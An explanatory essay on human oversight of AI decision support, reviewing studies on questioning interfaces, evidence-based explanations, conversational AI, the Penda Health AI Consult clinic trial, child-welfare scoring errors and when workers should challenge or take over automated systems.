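In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 204 people judge whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. One group had no help, another read explanations from an AI that was always right, and a third got the relevant information as a question. In an invented example, the explanation "One dishonest applicant does not show that most are dishonest" could become "Does one dishonest applicant show that most are?"

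People who were asked questions recognised more of the flawed statements than either of the other groups. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made them want more information before deciding. That is a good habit for someone reading political claims, but a clerk with people waiting may not have time to look anything up.

Because the AI was always right, the experiment can't show whether questions protect people from wrong advice. A question based on a mistake could lead a person to the same mistake, and she might hold to it more firmly because she seemed to have reached it herself. For example, "Could the beard account for the jaw?" suggests the answer yes no matter who is at the counter. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a design example based partly on this experiment, warns that measures against overreliance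 can backfire and that designers should test them with the system's actual users.

### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that the recommendation itself is the problem because it fixes a person's attention on one option. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, but never tells you what to do. When Miller asked more than 100 people at a talk which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster.

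Miller calls the second approach evaluative AI. The person proposes an option, the system supplies evidence for and against it, and the person can then try another. He intends it for decisions of medium or high importance that come up infrequently and leave time to explore. Decisions at a permit counter are important enough, but they often come up frequently and leave little time. The show of hands is also weak evidence about real work, since the audience was choosing between two imaginary friends and had no experience of working with either.

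In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues tested the idea on people recruited online, who judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about the house. One group also saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it. The other two groups saw no prediction. One of them saw the same evidence as the first group, and the other saw the evidence for and against all three prices.

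The researchers measured evidence by comparing how common a feature is under each option:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature if the option is true / probability of the feature if it is false)

Suppose 30% of high-priced houses are less than ten years old, compared with 10% of the rest. The ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm, which is the feature's weight, is about 1.1, so a new house is evidence for a high price. If central air conditioning is equally common in both groups, the ratio is 1 and the weight is 0, so it isn't evidence either way. A negative weight counts against the option. The software adds up the weights, assuming that the features are independent of one another once the price is known. Facial features often aren't independent in this way. A beard hides both the jaw and the outline of the cheeks, so a program that treated these as separate differences would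 count the beard twice.

People who saw the evidence for all three prices made better decisions than those who saw a recommendation. They repeated the AI's mistakes less often, but also failed to follow slightly more of its correct predictions. To measure decision quality and confidence together, the study had participants divide 100 points among the three prices. They scored best when they put the most points on the right one, so the improvement was more than a rise in confidence.

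Le and colleagues also asked participants to explain their choices. Those who saw evidence on every option focused more on it than on their own background knowledge. This focus did little harm when the facts on the screen were all that mattered. At the counter, it could defeat the purpose of involving the clerk, who may recognise the visitor or notice that someone is prompting him. Leaving out the recommendation removes one influence on the clerk, but the system still selects the evidence she sees.

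### Free conversation

Two experiments on conversation came to nearly opposite results. In the first, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, asked people to decide whether to admit applicants to a graduate school. The 153 participants had themselves been admitted to one. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's advice with an explanation after giving their own answer, and some discussed the case with the AI as follows:

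1. The participant rated how much each part of the application, such as the grades, raised or lowered the chance of admission.
2. The AI showed its own ratings.
3. The software pointed out large differences, and the two sides discussed them in writing.
4. Either side could change its ratings before the participant decided.

A statistical model supplied the AI's opinions, and GPT-3.5 put them into words. The AI changed a rating according to its own uncertainty (U) and the strength of the person's argument (S), which GPT-3.5 scored. Both run from 0 to 1:

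new rating = [(1 − U) × AI's rating + S × person's rating] / (1 − U + S)

Suppose the AI estimates that the grades add 13 points to an applicant's chance, and the participant thinks they take away 5. If the AI's uncertainty (U) is 0.2 and the strength of the participant's argument (S) is 0.8, the new rating is (0.8 × 13 − 0.8 × 5) / 1.6, or 4 points. An AI with no uncertainty would never move more than halfway toward the participant's rating, while a very uncertain one would move almost all the way in response to a good argument. Participants disagreed about whether the AI changed its rating too easily. A clerk who argues well for a mistaken view could persuade such a system to drop a correct warning, then take its agreement as confirmation.

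The researchers chose four hard cases on which the AI was right about half the time.

| | Advice with explanation | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 52% | 60% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 65% | 47% |
| Wrong when the AI was right | 29% | 32% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

People who worked alone took 23 seconds and were about as accurate as the other two groups, with no statistically significant difference from either. Those who received advice with an explanation were more confident than those who worked alone (6.0 against 5.6 out of 7), but not more accurate. The AI gave applicants from the United States 11 extra points and deducted 4 from applicants from Asia, and the discussion exposed this bias to 15 of the 48 people who talked to the AI. But the people who talked to the AI were less satisfied than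 those who worked alone.

Both groups that received advice gave their own answers before seeing it, so the improvement was in addition to any benefit from judging first. Talking may not explain all of the improvement, because the discussion group also had to rate each part of the application, which alone might have made them more careful.

The second experiment, in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and colleagues, 2025), compared ways of explaining advice on loan applications. Each of the 306 participants decided on ten applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right about seven of them. One group saw only the advice. Each of the other four groups could also use one type of explanation: a dashboard, a conversation with set questions to click on, a version of that conversation built around the three facts participants had based their first answer on, or a free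 conversation with an assistant running on GPT-4.

In the table, "switched rightly" covers cases where the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right. "Stood firm rightly" covers cases where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong.

| Help with the advice | Accuracy | Switched rightly | Stood firm rightly | Average length of session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 minutes |
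| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Set questions | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Set questions about the person's own reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 minutes |
| Free conversation | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 minutes |

Accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the groups, and every group did worse than the AI alone. Every kind of explanation made people give up correct answers more often, and free conversation had the largest effect. Compared with no explanation, only the set questions clearly increased the share of people who rightly switched answers. People who talked freely with the assistant also understood least well which facts the AI relied on.

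He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something better than they do. The participants who felt they understood the system best and found its explanations most useful also tended to rely on it too much. An office that chooses an assistant by asking its clerks which one they find most helpful could therefore choose the one that misleads them most.

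One likely reason for the opposite results is that the participants talked about different things. *Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts remedies for overreliance into those that make people consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the AI. Ma and colleagues had people defend their own ratings wherever these differed from the AI's. The free conversation in the loan experiment was about the AI's reasons and did not require participants to defend anything. This can't be the whole explanation, because the questions about people's own reasons did not help much either. In that version, though, the AI's recommendation was already on the screen, so it did not test Miller's proposal. The AI in the admissions experiment was also wrong more often, which made doubting it more worthwhile.

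### When the extra step is worthwhile

Forms of conversation that make people doubt an AI help when it is wrong and hurt when it is right, so their value depends on how often it is right. In the meal experiment, participants who saw the advice immediately were right about 72% of the time after good advice and 8% after bad. With cognitive forcing, they were right 67% and 27% of the time. If those rates held for any AI, the two designs would be equally accurate with an AI that was right 79% of the time, and cognitive forcing would lower accuracy with an AI that was right more often. The same calculation for the admissions experiment puts the break-even point at 86%.

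These thresholds are rough. The losses after good advice were small and may be partly chance, and people would probably behave differently with an AI they knew to be better. The thresholds also rise, to 95% and 97%, if following bad advice means accepting an impostor and the office counts that as five times worse than rejecting good advice. Even then, an office whose system is right about 99% of visitors has no reason to slow down every decision. It should use the extra step only for visitors with middling scores, where the system is wrong much more often. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially.

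The time discussion takes is another reason to reserve it for doubtful cases. In the admissions experiment, discussion took 203 seconds longer per decision than advice with an explanation and produced about 7 more correct decisions per 100, which is roughly 46 extra minutes for each additional correct decision. If an office sees 200 visitors a day and 20 of them are doubtful cases, discussing those 20 would add 68 minutes of work at the same rate, while discussing all 200 would add more than 11 hours.

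### From paid participants to a busy desk

The experiments on meals, admissions and loans had no queue and no deadline. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, cited in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), used logic puzzles and found that time pressure changed how people used different kinds of AI help. A design that works well in a quiet setting may therefore not be the best one during the morning rush. A rule that the clerk must answer first can also fail, because a clerk in a hurry can press "Same person" without looking.

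Online participants have less reason to be careful than a clerk does. In the meal experiment, a wrong answer only slightly reduced a participant's chance of a $3 bonus. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly removing ingredients that were not on the plate. A clerk who has to face the visitor may check more thoroughly without any special design, so the design would have less to improve. But she also makes similar decisions all day and may come to trust a system that is usually right.

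Training seems to help somewhat. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared trained tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without any reasons, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online recruits 76%. The tutors also did better than the recruits when the AI highlighted passages to support a wrong label, with or without written reasoning. The groups did not differ significantly when the AI gave written reasoning without highlighting.

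Professionals can also give a system's advice too little weight. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who gave their own reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's became less likely to use its advice, even though it was more accurate. Miller adds that experts often reach good answers by intuition, so a design that forces them to reason slowly may waste their experience. For example, a clerk who can spot a forged passport by touch gains little from a list of its features.

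In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues came closer to the pace of real work by asking specialists in psychology and computer science to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline marks, and they wanted a way to exchange views with the AI. These were design workshops, so they show what specialists want but not whether a conversation would have helped them find more errors.

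The conversations in the two experiments also ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers have long since replaced. Newer models may give better reasons and admit doubt more readily. They are also more fluent, and in the loan experiment people followed the most fluent assistant most uncritically. An office should therefore test a new assistant on cases in which its advice is wrong, with its own clerks working at their usual speed.

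### One visitor, two screens

In the first version of the exchange, the clerk sees both images under the words "Same person, 85%. The eyes and ears match, and the beard explains the jaw." She glances at the visitor, sees the beard, and presses "Accept", all in ten seconds. The software lists only the points that support its recommendation, so it leaves out the mole beside the man's left eye that appears in the photograph but not in the camera image. The office's records will show that she agreed, but not whether she would have reached the same conclusion on her own.

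In the second version, the screen shows the two images and prompts her to judge whether they show the same person. She presses "Same person", and the software records her answer before it lists the evidence. The eyes and ears count for a match, and the missing mole counts against it. She asks the visitor about the mole. He says a doctor removed it, points to a faint scar, and hands her a newer identity card that shows him without it. She confirms her answer about a minute later than she would have with the first screen.

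The second screen doesn't show how strongly the system favours a match. Without weights next to the three points, the clerk may give the mole far too much importance. If she had turned the man away because of it, she would have refused a rightful holder she could have accepted with the first screen. If he had been an impostor, only the second screen would have given her a reason to ask.

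## When a worker should challenge the system

The clerk asked the visitor about his missing mole because the second screen listed it. Many screens show no evidence against their own recommendation, so the worker has to decide whether to dispute it. She can make a mistake by accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice. Some of the best evidence on how often people make each mistake comes from a group of clinics in Kenya.

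### Asking, checking, overriding and refusing

Suppose a clinician prescribes an antibiotic for a child with a fever, and the software warns her that the child probably has a virus. She can object in four ways:

| Response | What she does | What happens to the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for grounds | Opens the warning to see which entries in the record it rests on | She can still go either way |
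| Request a check | Orders a blood test, or asks a colleague to examine the child | It waits for the result |
| Override | Prescribes the antibiotic anyway | Hers takes effect |
| Refuse to proceed | Neither prescribes nor sends the child home until a doctor has seen him | Somebody else makes it |

When the warning is right, these responses have very different consequences. If she asks for the reasons behind it, she loses half a minute and can still follow the advice. If she overrides it, the child takes a drug he doesn't need. Refusing to proceed leaves the child untreated in the meantime, so it makes sense only when following and overriding could both do serious harm and someone better placed to decide is within reach.

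A worker therefore needs less evidence to question the system than to override it. Vague unease is enough reason to ask the system for its reasons. Before she overrides it, she should have a reason that she could state to a colleague and that the colleague could check.

### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Workers who are encouraged to challenge a system may also reject correct advice. This risk can be measured with AI Consult, software used by Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and work without a doctor in the room. As the officer fills in the patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o model reads the entries and returns a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a critical concern. The officer may accept, change or ignore the advice.

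*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult with 103 clinical officers, 52 with the tool and 51 using the same record system without it. They saw 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Family physicians who did not know which officers had the tool judged each reported failure.

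Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The raw odds of failure, meaning the number of failures divided by the number of other patients, were about 8% higher with the tool. After statistical adjustment, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

Differences between clinics may explain the reversal, though Agweyu and colleagues don't explain it themselves. They randomised officers, not patients, and their table of patients shows that the clinics contributed very different numbers to each group. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of those in the group without it. For the Pipeline clinic, the shares were 2% and 13%. If failures were more common at the clinics where more patients had the tool, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it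 was. The adjusted figure allows for differences between clinics and between officers.

Invented numbers for two clinics show how this can happen:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 failures in 3,000 patients (3.0%) | 40 in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 6 in 1,000 (0.6%) | 24 in 3,000 (0.8%) |
| Both | 96 in 4,000 (2.4%) | 64 in 4,000 (1.6%) |

The tool prevents a quarter of the failures in each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with the tool than without it because most of the patients it is used for attend the clinic where failures are common.

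In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, which fits this explanation. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so these are not 14 independent confirmations.

The adjustment also doesn't establish that the tool helped patients. The interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The researchers' best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, plausibly between 13 fewer and 1 more. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but doesn't mention that the raw count was slightly higher with the tool. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about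 139,000 people.

The tool had a clearer effect on the officers' notes. In the 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, the odds of a better rating with the tool were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for completeness. Prescribing did not visibly improve. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 42% in the tool group and 46% in the other group received correct antibiotic treatment, which for some meant no antibiotic. With only 315 such patients, chance could explain that difference. Software that points out gaps in notes can improve the notes even where the care stays the same.

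### One thousand red warnings

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and what the officers did about them. The paper's flow diagram gives these counts:

| Panel's view of the warning | Followed in full | Followed in part | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate, at least somewhat | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
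| Total | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

The panel rated 91.8% of the warnings safe, and officers did not follow 23.2% of all warnings. The panel judged 71.6% of the officers' decisions about the advice unjustified: 487 of the 573 decisions to follow a warning in part, 214 of the 232 decisions not to follow one, and 15 of the 195 decisions to follow one in full. The 71.6% is much higher than the share of warnings officers rejected because it includes many warnings they followed only in part.

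About 92 of every 100 such warnings are sound. If an officer rejects 23 of the 100 at random, she discards about 21 sound warnings and 2 unsound ones. Rejecting more at random would not help, because about 92% of those she discarded would still be sound.

The real officers did slightly better than that. They rejected 40% of the unsafe warnings and 22% of the safe ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart, although 42 unsafe warnings are too few to measure that ability precisely. But because unsafe warnings were so rare, the officers rejected 206 safe ones and only 17 unsafe ones, or about 12 to 1. Those rejections did more good than harm only if following one unsafe warning is worse than ignoring 12 safe ones. If both mistakes are equally bad, an officer has to reject unsafe warnings at about 22 times the rate of safe ones for the good to equal the harm, for example by rejecting 44%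 of the unsafe warnings and 2% of the safe ones.

Few people could achieve that by judgement alone, but a check can bring them closer. Even when a worker's doubts are too unreliable to justify overriding the system, they can still be good enough for choosing what to check. Suppose the officers had doubted the same warnings but checked each one before deciding, and that a check gives the right answer nine times in ten. They would then follow about 185 of the 206 sound warnings they had rejected, and still reject about 15 of the 17 unsafe ones. If each check takes two minutes, the 232 checks add less than half a minute per warning across all 1,000.

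The panel may have been wrong about who was right in some cases, because its members judged the advice from records and an officer may have had a good reason that she never wrote down.

Clinicians using an earlier version of the tool seemed to follow potentially harmful advice more often than beneficial advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get advice. The reviewers considered 115 of the tool's responses potentially harmful, and 67 of those (58%) were reflected in the clinicians' final notes. The researchers calculate that clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

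The two percentages are measured differently, however. A harmful recommendation could match the final notes because the clinician had already planned the same thing. The researchers re-examined the 37 cases with major safety concerns and found that most involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. The review therefore gives good evidence that clinicians ignored useful advice, but weaker evidence that the software led them into mistakes.

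### The earlier rollout

Just before the trial, Penda had introduced the automatic version of AI Consult to about half its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared those clinicians with the rest over nearly 40,000 visits and reported much more encouraging results.

| | Earlier rollout | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | 22 April to 16 July 2025 |
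| Main measure | Errors that physicians found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Encouragement to heed warnings | Coaching, and a personal score compared with colleagues' | No added incentives or enforcement |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | No clear difference |
| Funding | OpenAI, which also took part in the analysis | Gates Foundation |

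The results are compatible, because the studies measured different things. Both found better notes, and neither found a clear difference in how patients fared. In the rollout, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better about a week later. Chance could explain that gap, and only about 40% of patients answered.

OpenAI makes the model inside the tool and took part in the analysis, which is a reason for caution. But the physicians who rated the visits did not know which clinicians had the tool. A bigger weakness is that these physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI had no role in designing or analyzing the later trial, though it gave Penda computing credits and technical advice.

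Coaching probably contributed to the rollout's results. The software also ran silently for clinicians without the tool, recording the warnings they would have seen. At first, both groups ended 35% to 40% of visits with a red warning unresolved, so showing the warnings made little difference. Penda then coached clinicians and told each one how often they left a red warning unresolved and how they ranked among their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% in the main period.

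A score like this can also penalize a justified challenge. The visit stays in red whether an officer correctly overrides a bad warning or never reads the warnings. If the clinic wants officers to use their judgement, it should have someone review a sample of overrides and remove the justified ones from the score.

### What counts as a good reason

A worker's confidence is a poor reason to reject the system's advice. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, interviewed staff who used the button version of AI Consult and found that clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar. Skipping it is sensible only if they know which familiar-looking cases they will get wrong. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR she thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The newer version of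 AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

A better reason is something specific about the case or the system. Five kinds of reason can justify a challenge, but each can also mislead the worker.

#### The worker sees something the system cannot

In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example from 1954, a formula may predict quite reliably that a man will go to the cinema this evening, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Similarly, a clerk at the counter may recognise the visitor from an earlier application, and an officer in a clinic may notice that a child is limp.

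Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that clinicians who are allowed to depart from a statistical prediction tend to see exceptions too often. A worker can guard against the same mistake by asking whether the fact behind an apparent exception is missing from the system's record, and whether including it would change the answer. For example, the impression that someone seems honest is missing from the record, but it does little to show whether a face matches a photograph.

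Sometimes the software fails to use a fact that is in the record. One clinician at Penda complained that the tool gave her a red warning for prescribing injections even after she had written that the patient was vomiting everything. The patient could not keep tablets down, so the clinician had good grounds to override the warning.

#### An input is wrong

In one case from the 2024 safety review, the software read "FGC" as female genital circumcision when the clinician had meant "fair general condition". A wrong input is usually easy to verify, and the worker can often correct it and run the system again. This is better than overriding the system, because the rest of its reasoning may still be useful.

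A wrong input does not always produce wrong advice. If a visitor's height is wrong in the file but the system compares only faces, the mistake gives the clerk no reason to reject the result. The clerk can correct the error and run the system again to see whether it affected the result.

#### The case lies outside the system's tested use

AI Consult once flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although the reviewers considered it normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Similarly, a face-matching system may not have been shown to work with a newly designed passport.

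A worker who dislikes a recommendation can always claim that her case is unusual. The organisation should therefore tell staff in advance which cases the system has not been tested on, so that they don't have to work out its limits during a consultation.

A system can also be more reliable on some kinds of advice than on others. In the rollout, Korom and colleagues compared the software's final signal with the physicians' ratings. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the treatment signal was red, compared with 34% where it was green. For diagnostic tests, the figures were 29% for red and 31% for green. A red signal about tests therefore gave a clinician little reason to think she had made a mistake, though the 29% comes from few visits and the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 41%.

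#### The output breaks a rule

If the system recommends issuing a permit on an expired passport, the clerk can check the date and the rule without judging whether the system is generally accurate. She should stop before issuing the permit even if the visitor is obviously genuine, because she may have no power to waive the rule.

The worker can still misremember the rule or overlook an exception. For example, the office may accept passports that expired within the last six months, and the system may have applied that exception correctly. She should look up the rule before refusing to proceed.

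#### An error would be severe and hard to undo

The severity of a case is a reason to check the system's advice but not to reject it, because ignoring correct advice can be as disastrous as following wrong advice. During the rollout's first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the software had issued several red warnings recommending oxygen and another look at the child's breathing. Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw the warnings, because they did not yet appear reliably on the screen.

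Based on the trial's numbers, if a check takes two minutes and always exposes an unsafe warning, checking all 1,000 red warnings would take about 33 hours and find 42 unsafe ones, or one for every 48 minutes of checking. That is worth the time to prevent a fatal dose, but too long if the warning only concerns how the officer words her notes. A clinic could require checks for a short list of dangerous steps and let its officers decide when to check the rest.

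### Call screeners and the wrong scores

A fault in child welfare software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether workers notice bad advice in real cases. Hotline staff there decide whether a report of neglect or abuse needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has helped them by predicting how likely the children are to be the subject of another report or be placed outside their home. It combines these predictions into a score from 1 to 20. If the score for placement is 18 or higher, a worker who wants to close the case without an investigation needs a supervisor's approval.

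After launching the tool, the county discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for parts of families' histories. The tool could therefore score a family with earlier contact with the authorities as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

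Unlike many people who oversee software, the workers could hear what the caller said and look up the family's records themselves. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarises the study, this gave them access to the correct version of information that the tool had miscalculated. Hiding the records to simplify the job would have removed their means of noticing the error.

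The findings don't show that the workers' decisions protected more children. The researchers compared displayed scores with recalculated ones, and even a correctly calculated score can be a poor guide to a particular child's safety. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study is weaker evidence of how workers would respond to large errors.

People may also notice errors more readily when they dislike the result. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discount those that were mistakenly harsh. An organisation whose workers override bad advice should check whether they catch errors in both directions.

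### Who does better alone

Whether challenges improve decisions overall depends partly on how well the worker and the system each perform alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

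The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A value of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium. A negative value here means the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
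| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with an AI than alone, but the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Results differed by task in one experiment that used the same design throughout, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own 73%.

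Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an office should encourage overrides mainly on the kinds of case where its staff outperform the system. Average performance across all cases can hide these. For example, a clerk may be worse than the software at comparing strangers' faces but much better at spotting a forged stamp.

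The experiments' results differed much more than chance would produce, so the average does not predict the result in any particular workplace. In most experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, and their results were too uncertain to show whether this works better. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

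The later experiments on loans and admissions fit the same pattern. People with the final say on loans did worse than the AI alone, which was usually right, but people who discussed admissions with the AI did better than the AI alone. The Kenyan trial can't show whether the pattern holds in clinics, because no patients received care from the AI alone.

### Speaking up in steps

A worker with good reason to challenge the system may still stay silent or express her doubt too weakly for anyone to act on it. Airlines recognised this danger after accidents such as the 1978 crash in Portland, Oregon. A United Airlines captain kept circling while the crew dealt with a landing gear problem. Other crew members mentioned the fuel level but did not press the point, and the plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

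Graded speaking-up procedures give people a series of increasingly forceful things to say. One from aviation, known as PACE, stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. Its steps can be adapted to the permit counter:

| Step | A co-pilot to a captain | A clerk using the matching system |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | "How much fuel do we need for this?" | Asks what the match rests on |
| Alert | "We have fuel for fifteen minutes." | Enters a fact, such as the missing mole |
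| Challenge | "We should land now instead of circling." | Holds the permit and requests a second check |
| Emergency | "We will lose the engines. Land now." | Refuses to issue the permit and calls a supervisor |

Hospitals use a shorter version called CUS, in which a nurse says first that she is concerned, then that she is uncomfortable, and finally that this is a safety issue. Under the related two-challenge rule, a person who gets no adequate answer raises the concern again and, if that fails, goes to someone with more authority. In the cockpit, a pilot whose second challenge fails may take the controls.

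The evidence for these procedures is mixed. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught trainee anaesthetists the two-challenge rule after a simulated operation, and the trainees challenged senior colleagues more effectively in the next one. Raemer and colleagues (2016) tested a workshop on speaking up in a randomised experiment with practising anaesthetists and found no clear improvement. Salas and colleagues (2006) reviewed the wider crew training that includes these skills. They found that participants generally liked it, but its effects on behaviour were less consistent and its effect on safety was uncertain.

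All of this research is about people challenging other people, where much of the difficulty comes from contradicting a superior. A clerk does not have to worry about offending a computer, but she may feel similar pressure if her manager ranks staff by how often they agree with the system, or if she has to interrupt a supervisor for every override.

Software also has to be designed to respond to each step, as a human colleague usually does without prompting. If the clerk enters a fact and the screen doesn't change, she can't tell whether the system considered it. AI Consult partly solves this by checking the record again whenever an officer changes an important entry. If the warning turns green, the new information has resolved it. If it stays red, the officer should reread the reason to see whether it accounts for her correction. If it doesn't, as with the patient who was vomiting, entering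 the fact again is pointless, and she should ask a colleague or override the warning.

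## When a worker should take over, and how control changes hands

When a clinical officer overrides one red warning, the software remains in charge of the next one. An override is enough when the fault affects a single patient. But sometimes a worker has reason to think the system cannot manage the task at all for the time being, and she then has to do the work herself, often at short notice.

### Four ways to step in

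At an ambulance dispatch desk where software assigns the vehicles, a dispatcher can intervene in four ways.

| Intervention | What the dispatcher does | Who handles the next call |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a question | Says which Church Street the caller means | The software |
| Overrides one output | Sends a different ambulance to this call | The software |
| Takes over the task | Switches off automatic assignment and assigns every ambulance | The dispatcher, until she hands the task back |
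| Stops the system | Shuts the software down because it is sending crews to wrong addresses | Nobody, unless someone has arranged a replacement |

An override works well for an isolated mistake. If the dispatcher has replaced eight of the software's last ten choices, she is already checking every one, and the software saves her little work. Taking over lets her plan the ambulance assignments together instead of correcting them one at a time.

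Stopping the system ends its mistakes but leaves the work undone. After the dispatcher shuts the software down, the callers are still waiting.

Organisations rarely give a worker all four powers. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies that run driverless vehicles what their remote staff could do. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that its staff can advise a truck but cannot drive it. Tesla replied that its staff may drive a car slowly as a last resort.

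### What should trigger a takeover

Five events are good reasons to consider a takeover. Each one helps only if somebody, or some part of the system, can detect it.

| Trigger | Example | Who can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification keeps failing | The software asks about the same address three times | The system, by counting, or the worker |
| The system's evidence conflicts with the worker's | The map shows an open bridge, and a crew reports that it is under water | The worker, if she sees both |
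| The case is outside the system's tested use | A flood closes half the district's roads | The system, if its designers gave it limits to check; otherwise the worker |
| The connection fails | The desk loses contact with an ambulance's computer | Both ends, when an expected signal does not arrive |
| A person affected asks for a human | A caller says that the automated questions make no sense | That person, who needs a way to say so |

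A system can count failed questions only if it recognises that they concern the same problem. If it rewords the question each time, its log may record three successful exchanges when the dispatcher still has one unresolved address. With a fixed limit, such as two unusable answers about one case, the system would hand her the case before she starts ignoring its questions.

Conflicting evidence is harder to catch because the worker has to be watching for it. Waymo told Markey in a letter that its assistants do not monitor the cars for problems and respond only when a car requests help. Tesla's staff cannot choose when to connect to a car, because software assigns them to requests for help. In both cases, an assistant has no chance to correct a car that is wrong but registers no uncertainty, because the car does not request help.

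A lost connection is an unusual trigger because it also prevents the remote worker from helping. The vehicle must handle the situation without help, or somebody must go to it. Motional, another of the seven companies, may send nearby field staff when remote staff cannot resolve a problem.

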